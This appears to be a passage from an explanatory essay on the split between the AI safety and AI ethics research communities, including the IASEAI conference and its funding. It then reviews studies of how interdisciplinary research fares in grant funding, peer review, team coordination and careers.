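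Bo and colleagues also warn against what they call human-washing, where researchers add human participants to make a study look valid but don't do the work rigorously. If conferences began to require a human study in every paper, researchers with little time and no training would have a strong incentive to run a quick online survey. The warning is more credible because Bo and colleagues do human research themselves and want more of it. Their figures may overstate collaboration, because they recruited mainly at a conference for both communities, which people who avoid the other field had less reason to attend.

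### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

That conference belongs to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two communities together. According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists committee members from both communities, including Max Tegmark, a physicist known for warning about extreme risks, and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs.

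The first conference took place at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, ICT4Peace reported. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had said that smarter machines replacing humans was a graver threat than bias, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel there on human values and social norms, and researchers from the German institute DFKI helped organise a workshop on future interdisciplinary collaboration.

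Experts who attended told Bo and colleagues that they liked having such a venue but felt that it still reflected safety more than ethics. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher found the attempts to bridge the two fields superficial and said they "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller note that the association's call for papers still tends to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks. Attendees can therefore spend three days at the same event and hear mostly about their own field, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call compartmentalised coexistence.

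The association's funding is consistent with the remark about money. The Future of Life Institute, a charity best known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI, gave it $1.85 million, according to the institute's grant page *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another $1.95 million in July 2026, according to a second grant page with the same title. Both grants were for general support, so they don't show that the funder influenced the programme. Still, an ethics researcher who already believes that safety has the money will notice that this charity funds the association.

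Nobody has yet measured whether people who meet at the conference go on to work together. Roytburg and Miller's method could help answer this if someone repeated the count in a few years and compared attendees with similar researchers who did not attend. The association has already helped people who study the divide, since Roytburg and Miller published in its proceedings and Bo and colleagues found most of their participants there. Much of the evidence for the divide therefore comes from people with an interest in bridging it.

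### Joining the communities or keeping them apart

Some problems need both fields at once. A hypothetical filter catches 90% of toxic messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English, but 5% in a minority dialect. If a tenth of harmless messages are in the dialect, the filter wrongly blocks 1.4% of them overall. A safety team that looks at the 90% and the 1.4% will approve the filter, while an ethics team that looks only at the difference between dialects may want to withdraw it, which would let more toxic messages through. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research that found this kind of bias in real methods for reducing toxic language, and they want systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards affect each other.

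Decisions about open models, which anyone can download and change, also concern both fields. Safety researchers worry that criminals will remove the safeguards, while ethics researchers worry that a few companies will control AI if nobody else can run it. A government that hears from only one field will underestimate either the risks of open models or the harm of restricting them.

Separate advice can affect the law as well. Roytburg and Miller argue that each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture. They cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they say concentrates on technical control and largely neglects bias, and UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which do not engage with long-term catastrophe. The contrast is not complete, because Bo and colleagues cite the same safety report as calling for records of how much harm deepfakes do. But the EU's code of practice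 makes a similar division. Every signatory must assess certain risks, including loss of control, but need only consider others, including discrimination.

These are reasons to work together on particular problems, and they don't require a single community. Most of the work is separate for good reason. Someone who helps welfare claimants appeal against automated decisions would gain little from time spent learning about hidden triggers in models. Some disagreements are also about values, such as how to divide spending between helping people in need now and preventing a disaster that may never come. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against turning such differences into a false consensus, and accept that bridging the two fields isn't always desirable.

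A merger would also be unequal. If safety researchers have more money and presence, as the governance researcher said, a joint field would probably adopt their questions and methods. Ethics researchers would find it harder to say publicly that those are the wrong questions, and safety researchers would lose critics who don't depend on the same funders. Defenders of a merger could reply that separate fields let the richer one ignore the poorer one. The safety papers that never mention ethics seem to confirm this. But a merger would not necessarily fix the problem, because researchers can also ignore colleagues in their own field.

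Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the results. Mixed panels are a good idea because a reviewer from the other field can spot an assumption that insiders share. Compulsory co-authorship is riskier because it would add links between the two fields even if the social scientist only added a paragraph, much as a compulsory human study could lead to human-washing. Roytburg and Miller's proposal for shared benchmarks is more promising. A single test would check whether a model resists jailbreaks and also treats groups of people fairly, so a team that worked on the toxic-message filter would have to report the 5% beside the 90%.

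## What studies of funding, publishing and teams show about mixing disciplines

Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed panels and joint workshops to AI safety and ethics researchers, and the same advice is common in other sciences. Researchers have studied how interdisciplinary work fares at each stage from grant application to citation, and have tested a little of the advice. Their data come mostly from other subjects, but AI risk centres also depend on funders, reviewers and colleagues who trained in a single discipline.

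### The chance of winning a grant

In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme for its 2010 to 2014 funding rounds. The programme covers every academic field, and the council supplied data on rejected proposals, which most earlier studies lacked.

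Applicants to the programme choose from 1,238 field codes and give each one a percentage. The codes form a tree, in which biological sciences contains evolutionary biology, which contains narrower fields. To measure how far a proposal spreads across the tree, Bromham and colleagues borrowed a measure of biodiversity. Ecologists use it to give a higher score to a wood with an oak, a fern and a moss than to one with three kinds of oak. For a proposal in two fields, it works out as

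score = 4 × p × q × d

where p and q are the shares of the two fields and d is the distance between them, from 0 for the same field to 1 for the most distant. Multiplying by 4 gives an even split between the most distant fields a score of 1. The distances in the table are invented, and the last column comes from the curve that Bromham and colleagues fitted to their data.

| Proposal | Shares | Distance | Score | Chance of funding |
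|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics alone | 100% | | 0 | 20.5% |
| Genetics and biochemistry | 50% and 50% | 0.3 | 0.30 | 18.6% |
| Genetics with a little sculpture | 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.36 | 18.2% |
| Genetics and sculpture equally | 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 14.7% |

On average, a researcher would have to write about five single-field proposals to win one grant, but about seven of the most interdisciplinary kind.

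Bromham and colleagues found that interdisciplinary proposals did worse in nearly all fields. This counts against the explanation that such proposals mix fields that do well with fields that do badly, since the weaker fields would then gain from mixing. The penalty was almost the same after allowing for the type of university. It was linked to a project's subject, not the size of its team. Proposals with more lead researchers did slightly better, and they were hardly more interdisciplinary than the rest.

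That leaves two main explanations. Reviewers may be unable to judge the half of a proposal that lies outside their field, or the proposals may be weaker because the applicants spent time learning each other's methods. The Australian data can't separate the two. There is some evidence that the reviewers matter. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) cites a study by Seeber and colleagues in which the penalty shrank when proposals did not go to single-discipline panels. *A measure of knowledge flow between specific fields* cites an older study by Porter and Rossini, who blamed the lack of an established group of peers. A project on virology and machine learning has this problem, since few people can referee both halves.

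### Funding over a longer period

Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, reached a more favourable conclusion by tracking researchers rather than proposals. Their data covered 44,419 grants that Britain's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a broad area such as medicine or economics, so they counted researchers with grants from at least two councils as interdisciplinary.

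Interdisciplinary researchers, meaning those with money from two councils, tend to work at richer universities, so Sun and colleagues paired each one with a single-council researcher who had a similar record from 2006 to 2010. They matched the 709 pairs on university, number and size of grants, team size, publications and citations, among other things. From 2011 to 2018, the interdisciplinary researchers led an average of 0.23 more grants each, or about one extra grant for every four people. The plausible range is from almost zero to 0.43. Their grants also ranked about three percentile points higher in value among grants from the same council and year.

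Both studies can be right. Suppose a specialist submits 10 proposals and wins 20% of them, while an interdisciplinary researcher submits 15 and wins 15%. On average, the specialist gets 2 grants and the interdisciplinary researcher gets 2.25. Someone whose work suits two councils has more places to apply. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so they could not check this explanation. They think it more plausible that interdisciplinary researchers gradually become better at attracting funding.

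The British study also compared only researchers who had already won grants, so a young researcher who tried to combine two fields and left science without winning one would not appear in the data. Its definition of interdisciplinary is also loose. A chemist who runs one project on batteries and a separate one on drugs could qualify by having money from two councils, without integrating the two projects.

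Sun and colleagues also found that researchers funded by several councils had more collaborators and more often connected people who did not otherwise work together. A few prolific authors connect AI safety and AI ethics in a similar way. These contacts may help the researchers win later grants. But the network links people who shared a grant, so anyone who joins large teams will look well connected.

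### Careers

The advantage may come too late for someone starting out. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, Sun and colleagues found that papers from interdisciplinary researchers' grants ranked about 3.7 percentile points lower for average citations in their first five years. Hiring and promotion committees often look at citations, and a researcher on a three-year contract can't wait for a later advantage. Fontana, Iori and colleagues describe a conflict in which researchers need an interdisciplinary approach to make advances and get funding, but universities still judge them by the criteria of traditional fields.

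In *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move*, Riccardo Fini reports that he and three co-authors found that colleagues penalise interdisciplinary scientists more heavily the better they perform. Poor quality is hard to blame for this pattern, since the best researchers would then escape the penalty. Fini says colleagues see these scientists as a threat to the status quo, but that motive is an interpretation, since committees rarely admit to protecting their territory.

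Centres like the Oxford institute can shield their staff from this, but only until the contracts end.

### Getting a paper accepted

Most studies of interdisciplinary papers start with published ones, so they can't show which papers journals rejected. Xiang and colleagues used records from the Institute of Physics' publishing company to analyse 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals between 2018 and 2022, including many that the journals rejected.

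They separated two things that earlier researchers had often treated as one. A paper can be interdisciplinary in its topic, which they measured from the title and abstract, or in its knowledge base, which they measured from the works it cites. Both scores use the same formula:

I = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of fields i and j, sᵢⱼ is how similar those fields are, and the sum runs over every pair of fields, including each field with itself. Suppose a paper about air pollution and asthma is half physics and half medicine in its topic, and the similarity between the two fields is 0.2. Its topic score is

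1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.40

If 80% of the paper's references are to physics and 20% to medicine, its knowledge-base score is 0.26. The sample averages were 0.32 for topic and 0.47 for knowledge base, so the paper has a broader topic and narrower references than average.

| One standard deviation more | Chance that a reviewer is positive | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary topic | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
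| Interdisciplinary knowledge base | +0.7 points | +0.9 points |

These effects are small, given that the journals accepted about half the papers in the sample, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that fear of rejection should not deter researchers. The two kinds of breadth have a larger effect together. With the scores I invented for the asthma paper, their fitted model would predict a chance of acceptance about four percentage points lower than for a paper with average scores on both.

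Xiang and colleagues' figures also show that broad references reduce the penalty for a broad topic. The penalty falls by a bit less than half when the breadth of references is one standard deviation above average, and it disappears only at about 2.3 standard deviations, which few papers reach. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that a broad topic carries no penalty when the references are equally broad.

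Both kinds of breadth were associated with better results in journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects. In single-subject journals, both were associated with a lower chance of acceptance, although reviewers there still favoured broad references. Xiang and colleagues advise citing widely even in single-subject journals, which fits the reviewers' recommendations better than the editors' decisions.

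The sample probably understates the penalty because rejected papers are underrepresented. The researchers could score only manuscripts they found in a public database, and rejected papers are less likely to be there. Rejected papers made up 60.5% of all submissions but only 45.1% of the sample. If journals reject broad papers more often and their authors then abandon them, the true penalty is larger. The journals are also mostly in the physical sciences, where a distant combination might be physics and medicine. A paper that combines machine learning and constitutional law could fare differently.

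Researchers' accounts of peer review suggest why topic matters. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary software engineering research, 14 participants gave examples of reviewers who lacked expertise. One said software engineers had called parts of a paper incorrect even though a psychologist or an AI researcher had led that work. Another said reviewers wanted more interviews from a study of marginalised groups, whose members are hard to recruit. Rejected authors have a reason to blame reviewers, and some of those reviewers may have been right. But the complaints match what Bo and colleagues heard from AI researchers, who also disagreed about whether a few careful interviews count as evidence.

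### What it costs to work together

Once a project has money, its members have to make their work fit together. The time and effort they spend on this, instead of on the work itself, is the coordination cost. A simple invented model shows how fast it can grow. If everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of them with each other member of the team, a team of n people has

n × (40 − (n − 1))

hours left for research. Five people have 180 hours and 20 people have 420, but 30 people have only 330. Now split the 30 into five groups of six, and let one coordinator from each group meet the other four coordinators. The team has 1,030 hours left.

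Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied coordination in 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. They also did less to coordinate their work, and the statistical analysis suggested that this explained the poorer results. Dividing responsibility for tasks clearly and passing knowledge between the researchers predicted success particularly well.

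This is encouraging, because a team can change how it coordinates more easily than where its members work. But it is still a correlation, and good results may have caused some of the coordination, since people have more reason to meet when a project is going well. The main finding is also about working across universities rather than disciplines. Two biologists in different cities may find it harder to work together than a biologist and a lawyer on the same corridor.

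A study described by the National Academies gives some support for putting everyone in one building, as the Oxford and Cambridge centres did. It covered more than 48,000 staff at an Indian technology company, who submitted ideas for innovations before, during and after the pandemic. The average quality of ideas fell when staff worked from home, and under hybrid work the number of ideas fell as well. The researchers thought fewer chance conversations were partly responsible, though much else changed in those years.

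Dividing a team into groups saves time, but it also cuts direct conversations between disciplines. In the model with five groups, a biologist learns what the computer scientists found only through two coordinators. For linked questions such as outbreak risk, those direct conversations are the ones the team most needs.

Teams can also split without anyone planning it. Psychologists call a division that runs along several differences at once a "faultline", for instance when all the lawyers on a project are also older and work in another city. According to the National Academies, such divisions are associated with more conflict, poorer performance and less discussion of what members know. A centre could reduce the risk by hiring both senior and junior people from each field.

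### Which combinations have an impact

The evidence on citations is mixed. Xiang and colleagues cite studies in which moderately interdisciplinary papers received more citations, especially over the long term, but their results also varied more. Sun and colleagues cite work in which combinations of neighbouring fields did well, while readers tended to see distant combinations as too risky or unorthodox. In their own study, interdisciplinary British researchers received fewer citations, though they counted only the first five years.

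Higher variation in results can be worth having. If ten unusual projects each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough and otherwise produce almost nothing, there is a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough. A centre that needs a single good method for detecting new viruses might prefer those projects to ten ordinary ones that each produce a modest result, but a young researcher who will work on only one project might prefer an ordinary one.

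Studies of unusual combinations overlap heavily with studies of interdisciplinarity. Researchers often measure how unusual a paper is by how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of sources. Xiang and colleagues report that one such measure correlates at 0.89 with a common measure of interdisciplinarity. They also cite research at 49 journals in which reviewers and editors judged more novel papers more favourably. That result fits their own finding about broad references, but it is not separate evidence for it, because both measures come from reference lists.

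Comparing only published papers can mislead if journals are more selective with interdisciplinary work. Suppose 100 specialist manuscripts and 100 interdisciplinary ones have the same spread of quality, from 1 to 100. If journals accept the best 50 specialist papers but only the best 40 interdisciplinary ones, the published interdisciplinary papers will average 80.5 and the specialist ones 75.5, even though mixing fields did not improve quality. This kind of selection may explain part of the citation advantage in earlier studies.

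Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, report good results when single-field grants pay for interdisciplinary work. If selection does not explain the result, a centre might do well to let its biologists keep applying to biology funders. The effect probably also depends on the field. According to an essay in Information Matters about another large study, the value of mixing varies with a discipline's norms and with how easily its ideas combine with others.

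Xiang and colleagues cite several studies in which teams with varied backgrounds wrote higher-impact papers. In research on companies, the National Academies also found that teams with members from different functions, such as marketing and finance, consistently performed better, while a mix of education levels or lengths of service made no difference. Teams seem to benefit when their members know different things that bear on the task.

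It is harder to measure whether a team has the specialists its question needs, and there is little evidence on this. A count of disciplines goes up by one whether a study of vaccine refusal adds a psychologist or an astronomer. The closest large-scale evidence is Xiang and colleagues' finding that broad topics fare better with broad references, but a reference list shows what people cited, not who did the work.

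The National Academies recommend a task analysis, in which a team lists its tasks and the skills each one requires before recruiting anyone. A team planning a trial like Active Site's could learn from this list that it needs a psychologist or a specialist in extremism as well as biologists and statisticians. But scientists often find collaborators through friends and conferences first, and choose a research question afterwards.

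Adding useful members to a team does not always improve its work. The National Academies cite evidence that large teams tend to make quick, incremental advances, while small ones produce more innovative work that takes longer to have an effect. They note in the same report that adding newcomers was associated with lower impact, especially in small teams, which conflicts with older research on other kinds of team.

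### Advice for teams and how well it has held up

The National Academies' report recommends practices for each stage of a project, including regular reviews of what went well and badly. Four of its ideas apply directly to mixing disciplines.

| Practice | What it involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Members agree early on what their main terms mean | Case studies and research on other kinds of team |
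| Written agreement | Members write down how they will behave and, often, who does what and who gets credit | The same, plus reports from a few training programmes |
| Integration specialists | Generalists or facilitators connect the fields | Plausible, but the effect on science teams still needs study |
| Credit in promotion | Committees reward shared work and papers outside a person's main field | Expert opinion and analyses of current incentives |

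A shared vocabulary is most obviously useful in AI research, where "uplift" has at least three meanings. A company and a government institute could both report a doubling and mean different things. Agreeing on a definition takes an hour or two, so a team hardly needs a trial to justify it. There is less support for the stronger claim that a shared vocabulary improves a team's research.

Written agreements also take little effort. The National Academies define a team charter as a document that members write at the start to set out acceptable behaviour. Teachers of one course for research teams reported that contracts helped members deal with problems. In another programme, two-thirds of trainees said they planned to keep collaborating and using tools such as author agreements. The trainees' approval is weak evidence that these tools work, but an agreement about authorship can at least prevent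 a quarrel between an economist who expects names to be listed alphabetically and a biologist who expects to be listed last as head of the laboratory.

The lack of evidence matters more for integration specialists because hiring one means paying a salary. The argument for having them is that nobody else has the job of connecting the fields. The National Academies suggest that some teams should prioritise such people, but also list the effect of team facilitators among the questions that need research. *A framework for creating effective team integration in interdisciplinary research*, an article on i2Insights, recommends building relationships that go beyond professional roles. It draws on a doctoral study of one academic team, which is enough to suggest the idea but not to show how often it works.

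Changing promotion rules would address a problem that many researchers describe. The National Academies want promotion committees to value different authorship roles, publications in interdisciplinary journals and work that helps a team function. There is no evidence yet of how much this would improve the research. It would also make committees' decisions harder, because they would have to distinguish people who kept a project working from people who only attended its meetings.

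Studies of training show how uncertain advice about teams can be. The National Academies describe an "innovation lab", a workshop where early-career scientists from different fields develop projects together. Researchers compared participants with scientists who had taken part only in ordinary activities, and followed some outcomes for up to 21 months. Participants were more likely to say they intended to apply for grants, but their attitudes to collaboration and their productivity differed little or not at all from the other group's. After another workshop, held over two half-days, academics felt more ready to collaborate and trusted each other more, but they were no clearer about their teams' roles, goals or procedures. Cummings and Kiesler's results suggest that teams should sort these out.

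Few interventions have been tested even this much. Training ranges from one-hour talks to semester-long courses, and some organisers do not evaluate theirs at all. Funders pay science teams to do research but rarely pay anyone to study the teams. Teams are also hard to study because scientists are busy and some distrust interviews and surveys. A National Academies committee asked for more such research in 2015. The 2025 committee found that the money had not come, though people had downloaded the earlier report more than 31,000 times.

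A large funder could run a randomised trial of whether integration specialists help collaborations produce joint results. If half of all collaborations normally produce one, and a specialist raises this to 60%, the trial would need about 420 collaborations with a specialist and 420 without, according to the sample-size formula from the Active Site trial. No AI risk centre has that many projects, but a national research council funds hundreds a year. It could offer specialists to a random half of its new teams and compare the results a few years later.

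### Outcomes that matter to a risk centre

A centre that exists to reduce a danger would still need a measure of success other than grants, acceptances and citations. These measure how other researchers respond to its work, and they can even be lower when the centre does something useful. If a biosecurity specialist persuades colleagues not to publish a dangerous method, the centre publishes one fewer paper, but the world may be safer. If an economist finds that a safeguard costs more than it is worth, the finding may help a government but attract no citations.

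The National Academies suggest that funders also look at how well a team works together and what its members learn. But a team that works well together can still agree on a wrong estimate. A centre could test its answers more directly by recording each specialist's estimate before and after colleagues from other fields comment on it, then checking which was closer once a trial or an event settles the question. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects forecasts this way, and the virologists who overestimated how well the novices would do in the Active Site trial would have been a good group to start with.
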